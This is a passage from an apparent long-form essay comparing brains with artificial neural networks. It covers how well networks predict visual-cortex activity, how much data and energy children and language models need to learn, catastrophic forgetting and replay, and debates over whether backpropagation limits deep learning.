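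Encoding scores miss this problem because researchers compute them on ordinary images, where many different networks agree. Predicting the response to an image built from the model's own features is much harder. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared a standard network, ResNet-50, with a version trained to resist adversarial images. Both predicted the responses of IT sites almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to make series of images that should drive a site's firing up or down by set amounts, and showed them to the same monkey the next day. The two models differed greatly in how well their images controlled the neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports the same kind of divergence among leading models.

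Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, a computational neuroscientist at Columbia, likewise favours experiments for which models make different predictions, according to the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). If five models all predict the same neural response to a photograph of a dog, recording that response gives little evidence about which model is right.

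### Better recognition without better prediction

Improvements in image recognition have not kept producing better models of the brain. In an early analysis, networks' accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.92 with their ability to predict IT, though the link was already weaker among the best networks. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on new recordings from two monkeys and found that the more accurate networks predicted IT less well. A network with 74.3 percent accuracy predicted IT as well as one with 84.9 percent. The recordings covered only 14 images per monkey, though the researchers showed each at many positions.

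In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the test to hundreds of networks, 111 of which recognised objects about as well as people. On Brain-Score, the match with IT improved as networks approached about 70 percent accuracy on ImageNet, where they explained roughly half of the neural variance. Beyond that accuracy, the match declined. EVA-02, a network from 2023 with better than human accuracy, matched IT no better than the small MobileNetV3 from 2019. The researchers suspect that accurate networks increasingly rely on cues that people don't use, such as background textures.

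Their best evidence for this comes from the 2023 study, in which they tried to improve the match by adding a second training goal that rewarded a network for relying on the parts of an image that people had marked as important. The six networks trained this way predicted IT significantly better than any of the others. Ordinary gradient-based training produced both kinds of network, so the better match came from the goal and the data, not from the learning algorithm.

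Others have disputed how far the decline goes:

- *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports on more than 600 networks trained from scratch under controlled conditions. As the networks grew, their match with neurons levelled off, while their match with primates' choices kept improving.
- *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that the match with the brain still rises with accuracy among the most accurate networks, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

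There is strong evidence that progress in recognition now does little to make networks better models of the brain. The evidence that it makes them worse models comes mainly from collections of ready-made networks, which differ in size, data and training method all at once, so the decline may not hold generally.

Most recordings used in these comparisons come from monkeys that are only looking at images. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with two macaques that saw the same 1,320 images while watching passively and while identifying the objects. The networks predicted IT activity less well when the monkeys were identifying objects, although engineers had trained the networks to recognize objects.

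### Predicting the network from the brain

All the scores so far measure how well network activity predicts brain activity. *Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on March 25, 2026) also measured how well neurons predict network units. Suppose IT neurons encode an object's shape and size, while a network encodes shape, size and background texture. The network could then predict every neuron perfectly, so a network-to-brain score would not show that the neurons cannot predict the texture units.

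*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) compared networks with recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, and York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions 300 more that showed the objects in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. Networks explained about 50 percent of the variance in the neurons, but the neurons could not predict many of the networks' units. The two monkeys' neurons predicted each other equally well. The network units that the neurons could predict were also better than the other units at predicting the choices of people and macaques.

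According to the university's account, Kar argues that a model that fails the reverse test is not a good hypothesis about the brain. This may be too strict, because a few hundred recording sites sample only a tiny part of IT, and the missing features might be present in unrecorded neurons or in other areas. A network layer also tends to vary in many more independent ways than a few hundred sites can capture, and the comparison between two monkeys does not fully control for this.

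Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by adding a training penalty that concentrated a network's activity into fewer independent dimensions. The share of the network's variance that IT neurons could explain rose from 12 to 29 percent, and the harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20 to 31 percent. Those figures imply a forward score of only about 33 percent after the change, so some of the new symmetry came from predicting the brain less well. Still, the asymmetry is not a fixed property of artificial networks. In the abstract of a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that larger networks and networks optimised for a single task do worse on the reverse test, while training on several useful tasks improves both directions.

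Yamins's group at Stanford proposed a different standard in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025). Researchers first find what kind of map links one animal's brain to another's, then allow only that kind between a model and a brain, in both directions. The group found no inherent conflict between predicting the brain well and identifying accurate models of its mechanism. If others adopt the standard, it would answer the complaint that a flexible map can make almost any network look similar to a brain.

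### From similar content to similar learning

A network could pass all of these tests and still have a different learning algorithm from the brain's. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) examine how researchers move from a model's success to claims about the brain. The risky argument is that if the brain worked as the network does, the network would predict brain activity, and since the network does predict it, the brain works that way. This conclusion doesn't follow, because other mechanisms could lead to the same prediction.

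How much a match between a network and the brain should change one's mind depends on how likely the match would be under the alternatives. Suppose a good match would be 90 percent likely if the cortex used backpropagation and 80 percent likely if it used another effective rule. Seeing a good match should then raise someone's confidence that the cortex uses backpropagation from 50 to 53 percent.

The available evidence suggests that the two figures are close. *Why brains learn similarly early on, but diverge later* (Leutenegger, 2026) compared five learning algorithms, including backpropagation and predictive coding, with recordings from people and macaques. In IT, a network already trained on ImageNet matched the recordings far better than any network built for the study, and Leutenegger concludes that the match there depends more on the quality of training than on the learning rule. This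 is one small comparison, and networks that learn poorly are a weak basis for ranking learning rules. But it agrees with the 2014 result, in which networks that had never used backpropagation matched IT, and with the 2023 repair, in which a new goal improved the match.

Encoding scores are therefore useful evidence about what information a brain area contains, and about which goals and experiences could have shaped it. To get evidence about learning, researchers should compare how the two systems change. MIT's *How visual learning happens in the brain* describes a step in this direction, in which a group trained monkeys to identify objects and trained networks on the same categories. Only some of the networks learned the way the monkeys did, and in those, the layer corresponding to IT changed much as the monkeys' IT had. All the networks used gradient descent, so the study could not compare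 learning rules. A later study could do so by training the same networks with several rules and checking which one reproduces the monkeys' changes.

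## Comparisons of data, energy and forgetting

Researchers can also compare brains and networks without looking inside either, by measuring how much experience and energy each uses to learn and how much each later forgets. Children usually do far better on these measures. The differences are real, but the learning rule is only one of several causes of each.

### The words a child hears

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated how much language people hear as they grow up. A child in a home with little talk hears around 100,000 words a month, and a child in a talkative home hears up to a million. The table compares these figures with the training data for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Many companies keep the size of their training data secret, but Meta reported 15.6 trillion tokens, the pieces of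 words that language models process. A token is about three-quarters of an English word.

| Learner | Calculation | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk | 100,000 × 60 months | 6 million |
| Five-year-old, much talk | 1 million × 60 months | 60 million |
| Keen reader aged 20 | 1 million × 240 months, plus 10 million a year from books for up to 15 years | About 400 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15.6 trillion tokens × 0.75 | About 12 trillion |

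Other estimates for children fall in the same range. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* assumes eight hours of exposure a day from age one to five, or 11,680 hours in total. At 3,600 words an hour, that is 42 million words.

Llama was therefore trained on about 200,000 times as many words as a five-year-old from a talkative home has heard, and about 30,000 times as many as the keen reader. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, Llama's training text would take a person almost a million years.

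These ratios overstate the difference in efficiency, because Llama also learned programming, law, chemistry and several languages that no five-year-old knows. Text is also only part of a child's experience. Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry ten bytes a second, the eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes in that time, nearly twenty times the size of Llama's training text. Much of that data is repetitive, however, because one moment looks much like the next. Blind children also learn to talk well, so vision can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

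### Models trained on a child's share of text

Researchers can study the gap more directly by giving a model about as many words as a child gets. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited teams to train models on 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another. Its main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs by the gate bark" and "the dogs by the gate barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

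In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) compared models from the first three rounds and related studies. The best one scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score about 90 percent. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report that some of the small models do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Trillions of extra training words therefore add little for this kind of grammar.

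The models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. To turn "the boy who is smiling is hungry" into a question, a speaker moves the second "is", not the first, to the front. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition argue that children hear too few such sentences to learn the rule from them, and so must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. On a test of such cases, a model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent overall and little better than chance on forming questions. Training on more text, up to 50 million words, did not improve performance on questions.

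Wilcox and other organisers of the challenge (2025) concluded that models can learn robust linguistic generalisations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a psychologically plausible way. Bazin and colleagues object to the stronger claim that such models have refuted Chomsky's argument. Both positions fit the scores, because the models have learned the common patterns but not the rare ones. Bazin and colleagues add that the models' failures don't show that innate grammar is necessary either, since a better model might succeed without it.

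Making the data more childlike has helped surprisingly little. Many teams ordered their data from easy to hard, but this did not reliably help. The same model got the same BLiMP score whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children or 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn differently. But children may not depend much on childlike speech either, which would weaken the evidence. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, hear very little speech directed at them.

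The word limits also understate how much text the models process. Entrants may go through their data up to ten times, so a model in the larger track can process a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers of an early round defended repetition by arguing that people can go back to their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers never justified this assumption.

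In the third round, which ended in 2025, the most successful of the 32 models had a modified training objective or architecture. One was trained by hiding the words it predicted least well, so that it practised on those. But in the 100-million-word track, no new entry scored higher overall than the previous round's winning design. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) describes the first round that also invited models that learn from pictures as well as text. None of the picture-and-text entries that year beat the organisers' own models.

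*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth BabyLM round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that led the public 10-million-word leaderboard on September 8. An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research behind the model, including the literature search, experiments and analysis. The model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, against 41.80 for the best outside team.

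The scores behind that average differ widely between abilities. The ten leading models that Yang and colleagues list scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP. They scored between 36 and 41 percent on judging everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5, and between 17 and 29 percent on a test of where an object is after someone has moved it. *Baby Scale* (2026) found a similar split in models trained on the speech around individual children aged 6 to 36 months. With more data, their grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than they did with synthetic text. Unlike these models, a child doesn't have to learn from sentences alone that a dropped cup falls.

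### Children speed up as they learn

Children may also learn more from each word as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, experience counts for the same amount at every age. The estimates of κ for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

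Suppose 10 percent of children say a word at 20 months, so the odds are 1 to 9. At 24 months they are 1.2 times as old. If κ is 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2 and about 12 percent say the word. If κ is 11, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2¹¹, or 7.4, and 45 percent say it.

Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Frank measured how fast each word became predictable and found κ close to 1, meaning that the models got steady returns from new data rather than the rising returns seen in children.

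Several things could produce the acceleration. Toddlers' memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and the words they know help them work out new ones. The reports also mix knowing a word with being able to pronounce it, so part of the acceleration may come from better control of the mouth. The study compares fitted curves, so it can't show which of these causes matters most. But its results make it less likely that children simply start with a large fixed advantage and then learn at the same rate as a model.

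### One child's video

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a network can learn from one child's experience. A boy called Sam wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1 percent of his waking life over that period. According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, this footage contained more than 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

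The network learned by association, as training made its representation of each utterance more similar to its representation of what the camera recorded at that moment and less similar to its representations of other moments. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby's Perspective, Using Headcam Footage* describes a test in which the model had to pick which of four images matched a word. It was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. It also recognised some objects in pictures from outside Sam's surroundings.

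Vong and colleagues conclude that simple associative learning is enough to acquire important parts of word meaning, without built-in knowledge specific to language. Their result supports this for common, visible objects. But the network received written transcripts already divided into words, while a baby hears continuous sound. It also benefited from Sam's choices, because the camera moved with his head and children tend to turn towards what interests them. The Max Planck Institute's article also emphasises that children learn actively and through several senses, which a recording captures only in part.

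A child learns from fewer examples than a model does, and the examples are also messier. In Sam's video, people often talk about things that are out of view, and most of what the camera sees goes unmentioned. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, cite evidence that models trained on selected web images and captions perform poorly on this kind of footage, and they have set up a public challenge to improve the results.

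### What evolution supplied

A common reply is that training a language model should be compared with evolution and childhood together. The model begins with random weights, while a baby begins with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

The best-known version of the argument is in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), by Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Zador points out that a colt walks within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt, which is too soon for any learning algorithm to explain. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows of their own. He describes evolution as an outer loop that adjusts the genome over generations, and learning as an inner loop that adjusts synapses during a single life.

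The genome limits what the outer loop can pass on:

- The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four letters and carries 2 bits, so the total is at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, a little under a gigabyte.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of every synapse's target would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The list of connections is about 600,000 times too long for the genome to hold, slightly less than the six orders of magnitude that Zador states. He calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. It does not apply to the nematode worm, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. The worm's list would need fewer than 60,000 bits, and its genome could hold thousands of copies.

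So the human genome can't specify the brain connection by connection. It has to encode rules for growing a brain, and a short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up any number of neurons. Zador thinks the bottleneck may be useful, because rules general enough to fit through it are likely to work in new situations.

This doesn't mean that people inherit little. The 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits would record every detail, including the accidental ones, and much simpler instructions may fix the parts that matter for behaviour. A mouse's genome, for example, evidently has room for the design of a burrow. The calculation also doesn't show how much data evolution's contribution is worth, because nobody can convert generations of natural selection into a number of words.

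The bottleneck also limits how closely pretraining can be compared to evolution. Llama's 405 billion weights take up 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each, about a thousand times the capacity of the genome. They encode English vocabulary and the dates of battles, which a genome does not. Evolution might supply a good learning rule, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and a useful arrangement of brain areas, but it can't supply a particular language, because any baby can learn whichever one the people nearby speak.

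The data gap between children and models comes partly from their different starting points, partly from the kind of experience they get, and partly from how much the models learn that a child does not. The learning rule could also contribute, but the BabyLM results provide little evidence about this because the leading entries all learned by backpropagation. Testing it would require training the same model with several learning rules on the same 10 million words.

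### Energy

An adult brain uses about 20 watts. Over 18 years, or roughly 158,000 hours, that comes to about 3,150 kilowatt-hours.

Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts each, which is about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. That is as much energy as about 6,800 human brains use while growing up, and it leaves out cooling, the rest of the computers, and earlier experiments. Larger runs have followed. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 310 million kilowatt-hours, as much as roughly 98,000 brains use while growing up.

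People often blame the hardware, since computers spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while a synapse stores its strength where it uses it. A rough calculation suggests that hardware is the smaller part of the difference. Suppose each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses passes on one spike a second:

| | Brain, birth to 18 | Llama 3.1 405B, training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
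| Operations | 5.7 × 10²² synaptic events | 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | About 670 |
| Energy per operation | 0.2 trillionths of a joule | 2 trillionths of a joule | About 10 |
| Total energy | 3,150 kWh | 21.6 million kWh | About 6,800 |

On these figures, the chips use about ten times as much energy per operation, and the rest of the gap comes from doing 670 times as many operations. This split depends on the assumed firing rate. At five spikes a second, energy per operation would account for a factor of 50 and the number of operations for a factor of about 140. A synaptic event is also not equivalent to an arithmetic operation, so the table supports only order-of-magnitude comparisons.

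The number of operations in training depends mostly on the amount of data. Training Llama took about six operations per weight for each token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. A learning rule with no backward pass could therefore save at most two-thirds of the energy, if it learned equally well from the same text. Training on a thousandth of the text would save 99.9 percent. Any energy savings from brain-like learning will probably come mainly from needing less data.

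Unlike a brain, a trained model can also be copied exactly. If 100 million people used Grok 4, its training energy would come to about 3.1 kilowatt-hours per person, which a brain uses in six and a half days. Every child has to learn to speak from the beginning, with their own 3,150 kilowatt-hours. Running a model also uses energy, but often not much. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 43 seconds. Long reasoning tasks use far more.

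### Why networks forget

An artificial network that learns one task and then another often loses most of the first, whereas a child who learns to ride a bicycle doesn't forget how to swim. This effect in networks is called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, when they taught a network to add one to a number and then to add two, and found that it quickly lost the first set of sums as it learned the second.

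A unit with two inputs is enough to show why a network forgets. Its output is the sum of each input times its weight, and both weights start at 0.5. Task A requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, and the unit already does this. Task B requires an output of 0 when only the first input is 1. The unit's output in that case is 0.5, so training lowers the first weight to 0. The unit now does task B correctly, but its output for task A has dropped to 0.5.

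This was avoidable, since weights of 0 and 1 solve both tasks. Training missed that solution because the loss for task B contains no information about task A, so training on B did not increase the second weight. If training alternates between the tasks and fully corrects each in turn, the error left on task A halves each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and the weights approach 0 and 1.

Large language models also lose old knowledge when they are trained on new facts. In 2025, Jessy Lin and others at Meta taught a model new facts by ordinary further training, and its score on a standard set of general questions fell by 89 percent. When they let training change only a small set of memory slots that the new facts used heavily and other text did not, the score fell by 11 percent.

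People can also lose what they have learned. In 2003, Christophe Pallier and others tested adults who had been adopted from Korea by French families between the ages of three and eight. The adults could no longer pick out Korean sentences from sentences in other languages, and their brains responded to Korean much as those of French people did. Later studies of adopted children found that some traces of the first language survive. Human memories can therefore be overwritten or become unreachable, though this usually takes years without practice, not hours.

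### Two memory systems and replay

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed a theory of how brains avoid the worst of this forgetting, called complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus records particular events quickly, using patterns of activity that overlap very little, so that one memory hardly disturbs another. The neocortex learns slowly, using overlapping patterns that capture what many events have in common. The hippocampus then reactivates its memories many times, and the cortex learns from this mixture of old and new, as the unit in the example learned from alternating tasks.

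"Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex" (1995) illustrated its theory with a network that knew some facts about animals and then had to learn about the penguin, a bird that swims and can't fly. When the network was trained on penguins alone, its knowledge of other animals got worse. When penguins were mixed with the other animals, it learned about penguins more slowly but kept what it knew.

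People with damage to the hippocampus struggle to form new memories of events but often keep memories from long before the injury, which fits the theory. Behavioural timescale plasticity, which can create a place field in one lap of a track, is the kind of fast change the theory requires.

Physiologists have also observed this reactivation. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that hippocampal cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. Much of this replay happens during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of activity that last around a tenth of a second. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and others detected the ripples in sleeping rats and interrupted them with a small electrical pulse. These rats were slower to learn which arms of a maze held food than rats that received the same pulses at other moments. The experiment shows that the ripples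 help memory, but not that they protect old memories from new ones, which is the part of the theory that matters most here.

Replay also affects how to count a child's data. If the brain rehearses its experiences at night, a child learns from each sentence more than once, and the ten passes over the training data that BabyLM allows are less artificial than they seem. Nobody knows how many times the brain replays a sentence, or whether it replays words at all, since most of the evidence concerns rats' memories of places.

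Engineers use the same remedy. In work published in 2015, DeepMind trained a network to play Atari games by storing past moments of play and training on random samples of them. For language models, the equivalent is mixing old text with new, which requires storing the old text and using more computation to process it again. Yang and colleagues used a related method in the 2026 BabyLM round. While their model learned to use information from earlier in a passage, a second part of the training kept its predictions on ordinary text close to what they had been.

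Backpropagation therefore accounts for less of the forgetting in artificial networks than people often suppose. A network trained with it forgets earlier tasks when tasks come in sequence but retains them when they are mixed. The learning rule still has some effect, since networks trained with prospective configuration forgot less than those trained with backpropagation on small alternating tasks. But most of the gap in forgetting between brains and networks comes from the order of the data and the networks' lack of a second, faster memory store.

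### Losing the ability to learn

Networks can also become worse at learning new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and others trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs. With some settings, its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with a single layer of weights. The network was tested only on the current task, so the drop was not caused by forgetting.

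As training continued, many hidden units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew large, and the remaining units became more alike. A new network does not have these faults because its weights start small and random. The researchers therefore changed backpropagation to reset a tiny fraction of the least useful units to new random values at each step. With this change, the networks kept learning through the whole series.

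The brain also renews some of its connections throughout life, as small dendritic spines appear and disappear. The resemblance to the remedy in the experiment is only suggestive, because the experiment concerns artificial networks. The result is more useful for correcting how people describe these networks. The usual procedure, gradient descent from small random weights, learns well at the beginning. Part of that ability comes from the starting weights rather than the learning rule, and it can be lost as training continues.

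Most commercial language models in 2026 avoid both problems because their weights stay fixed until the company trains a new version. The products built on them store new information outside the network, in saved notes, searchable files and long prompts. Etter counts this separation of training from use among the clearest differences between current AI and brains, which keep learning as they are used.

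### Learning from the prompt

A model with fixed weights can still learn a new task within a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a prompt defines a few invented words, the model can use them correctly in its next sentence. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others at Anthropic traced part of this ability to induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever token followed it. If "Mr Dursk" appeared earlier in the text, an induction head makes "Dursk" more likely after the next "Mr".

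In-context learning seems to need a great deal of text to develop. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing BabyLM models through prompts alone, without further training on each task, but concluded that the models see too little text to develop it reliably. They cite Olsson's finding that induction heads form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 30 to 60 times what a five-year-old from a talkative home has heard. Yet Frank noted in 2023 that even a child who has heard much less can learn the rules of a new board game at school. Children therefore become fast learners with far less language than models, which do so only through slow learning on a huge scale.

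When a network learns from its prompt, the new information is held in its activity and disappears when the conversation ends. This resembles working memory, such as holding a phone number in mind, more than it resembles storage in the hippocampus, which changes synapses. In 2018 Jane Wang and others at DeepMind proposed a closer parallel with the prefrontal cortex. In their account, dopamine slowly trains the connections in this area until its activity can adapt to a new situation within a few trials, without further changes to the synapses.

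The contrast between activity and weights is less sharp than it sounds. As a language model reads, it stores a key and a value for each token, two lists of numbers that it uses to look up relevant information when processing later tokens. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber showed in 2021 that, in a simplified form of the calculation, storing them is the same as adding their product to a table of temporary weights. Hebb's rule also changes weights by the product of two activities, so a model reading a prompt can be described as making fast Hebbian changes to weights that it later discards. Described this way, reading a prompt is closer to what the hippocampus does in the theory of complementary learning systems, because it is fast, records particular events and leaves the slow weights unchanged.

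Current systems mostly lack an efficient way to consolidate memories, which means moving selected contents from a fast store to a slow one without harming what is already there. A person who learns a colleague's name on Monday may still know it in March, after forgetting the details of that Monday. A language model can save the name in a note and look it up later, but this doesn't change its weights. Backpropagation can change the weights, so the lack of consolidation comes more from how engineers build and run the systems than from the rule that trains them.

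## What the comparison can and cannot be used to argue

People who compare brains with artificial networks usually want to reach a conclusion about AI. Some conclude that today's systems will reach a limit, others that biology no longer matters, and others that nobody should judge until neuroscientists know how the cortex learns. The differences between brains and networks are real, but none of these conclusions follows from them alone. Each also depends on a premise that links the brain to the machine, and that premise is usually the weakest part of the argument.

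### The argument that deep learning must be limited

The argument has four steps:

1. Brains do not learn by backpropagation.
2. Brains can do things that artificial networks can't, such as learning quickly from a few examples.
3. Brains can do these things because of the way they learn.
4. So networks trained by backpropagation will never do them.

Yoshua Bengio made the first two steps of the argument to Quanta Magazine in 2021, saying that brains "generalize and learn better and faster" than the best AI systems and that backpropagation doesn't fit the anatomy of the cortex. He treated both points as reasons to look for other learning rules and did not draw the argument's conclusion.

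Step 1 is well supported if it means only the 1986 procedure, and uncertain if it includes every related procedure. Step 3 has the least support. The data gap between children and models has several causes besides the learning rule, and so does forgetting. On hard tasks, learning rules that more closely resemble biology have so far roughly matched backpropagation at best.

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal difference learning with Andrew Barto, reaches a similar conclusion from animal behaviour. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that animals learn by predicting what will happen and by trial and error, not from examples of the right behaviour. Language models do learn from such examples, since their training text records what people said. Sutton concludes that the models have no real goal and don't change when something unexpected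 happens to them in use. Patel objects that people do learn by imitation. He says Arctic hunters have to copy their elders to learn to catch a seal, because nobody could work out all the steps alone. Sutton accepts the example but calls it a small thing on top of trial and error.

Nature contains more teaching than Sutton allows. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song and practises until its own song matches. Many researchers also describe eyeblink conditioning, in which climbing fibres carry the teaching signal, as supervised learning. Sutton could reply that the puff of air used in the training is a consequence of not blinking and doesn't show the animal how to blink.

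He is right that most commercial models don't update their weights while in use. But the remedy he and his colleagues tested for networks that lose the ability to learn still used backpropagation. His complaint is therefore about what language models learn from and when they stop learning, and it would still apply even if the cortex turned out to use backpropagation.

Step 4 is a prediction, so we can check it against what the systems do. At a 2023 panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (*CBMM10 Panel*), the Caltech vision researcher Pietro Perona said that no machine came close to "a lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results. In September 2026, the leading BabyLM model for 10 million words came from an AI system, Qiushi Engine, that had run the experiments itself. Systems of this kind run on networks trained by backpropagation. Machine learning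 experiments are easier to automate than biology experiments because everything happens on a computer, but nobody can look up their outcomes in advance.

This also bears on Sutton's position. When Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a learner has to discover facts about the empirical world. Running experiments is a way to discover such facts.

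Results like these refute the general argument but not every narrower one. Someone could still argue that networks trained by backpropagation will always need far more data than a child, because all the successful systems were first trained on enormous amounts of text.

### The argument that biology no longer matters

Other people accept that brains learn differently but don't think the difference matters. Many of them cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay on seventy years of AI research. The essay describes how researchers in computer chess, Go, speech recognition and vision began by building in their own understanding of the problem, and how general methods that could use more computation eventually outperformed these approaches. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried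 to use human understanding of the game.

Sutton objected to building in knowledge of chess or speech, which is different from knowledge of how synapses change. He wants designers to build in only general methods that can discover such knowledge, and he names search and learning as the two that keep improving with more computation. A rule copied from the cortex would also be a learning method, and if it got more from the same computation than backpropagation does, the bitter lesson would be a reason to adopt it. Convolution, one of the few built-in ideas he says modern vision networks still use, goes back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex of cats.

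Sutton does not think his essay favours language models, although Patel notes that people use it to justify making these models larger. Sutton sees them partly as a way of building in human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Geoffrey Hinton's argument is about the learning algorithm. He told the MIT panel that for fifty years he had thought making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but that he no longer really believed it. By the spring of 2023 he had come to suspect that digital networks trained by backpropagation are a better form of intelligence, one that could not evolve because it uses so much energy. Some of his reasons are stronger than others.

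Engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a digital model. If one copy trains on a chemistry textbook while another trains on a law report, the engineers can combine the weight changes so that both copies learn from both texts. People can't share knowledge this way, because a change to one person's synapses wouldn't carry the same knowledge in another person's brain. This advantage comes from digital hardware, so any learning rule that runs on a computer would have it, including one taken from the cortex.

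Hinton also compared how much brains and models know. According to Fortune (2023), he said that the technology behind ChatGPT has between 500 billion and a trillion connections, while a brain has about 100 trillion. Yet he said GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single person, so perhaps it has a "much better learning algorithm". If "hundreds" means 300, the model holds at least 30,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a brain.

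But the model was also trained on far more text. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4's training text, so this comparison uses Llama 3.1's, which has about 30,000 times as many words as a keen reader has encountered by age 20. If the model has 300 times as much knowledge as the person, it learned about a hundredth as much from each word. The factor of 300 is a guess, but the person learned more per word unless the model has more than 30,000 times as much knowledge.

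Brains have to learn from little experience with many connections, and language models have nearly the opposite problem. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain has some 40,000 synapses for every second of its life. Llama had nearly 40 tokens of training text for every weight. An algorithm that stores a lot of text in few connections may be poor at learning from a few experiences with many connections, so calling either algorithm better makes little sense without saying what it is better at.

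Hinton disputes that brains are much more data-efficient than artificial networks. People used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a blank network learning from the same few examples, he said, and the difference is much smaller if a large language model replaces the blank network. This correction is fair, since the undergraduate isn't blank either. However, the language model learns from those examples in its prompt, so its speed is a result of slow earlier training and isn't evidence that backpropagation learns quickly.

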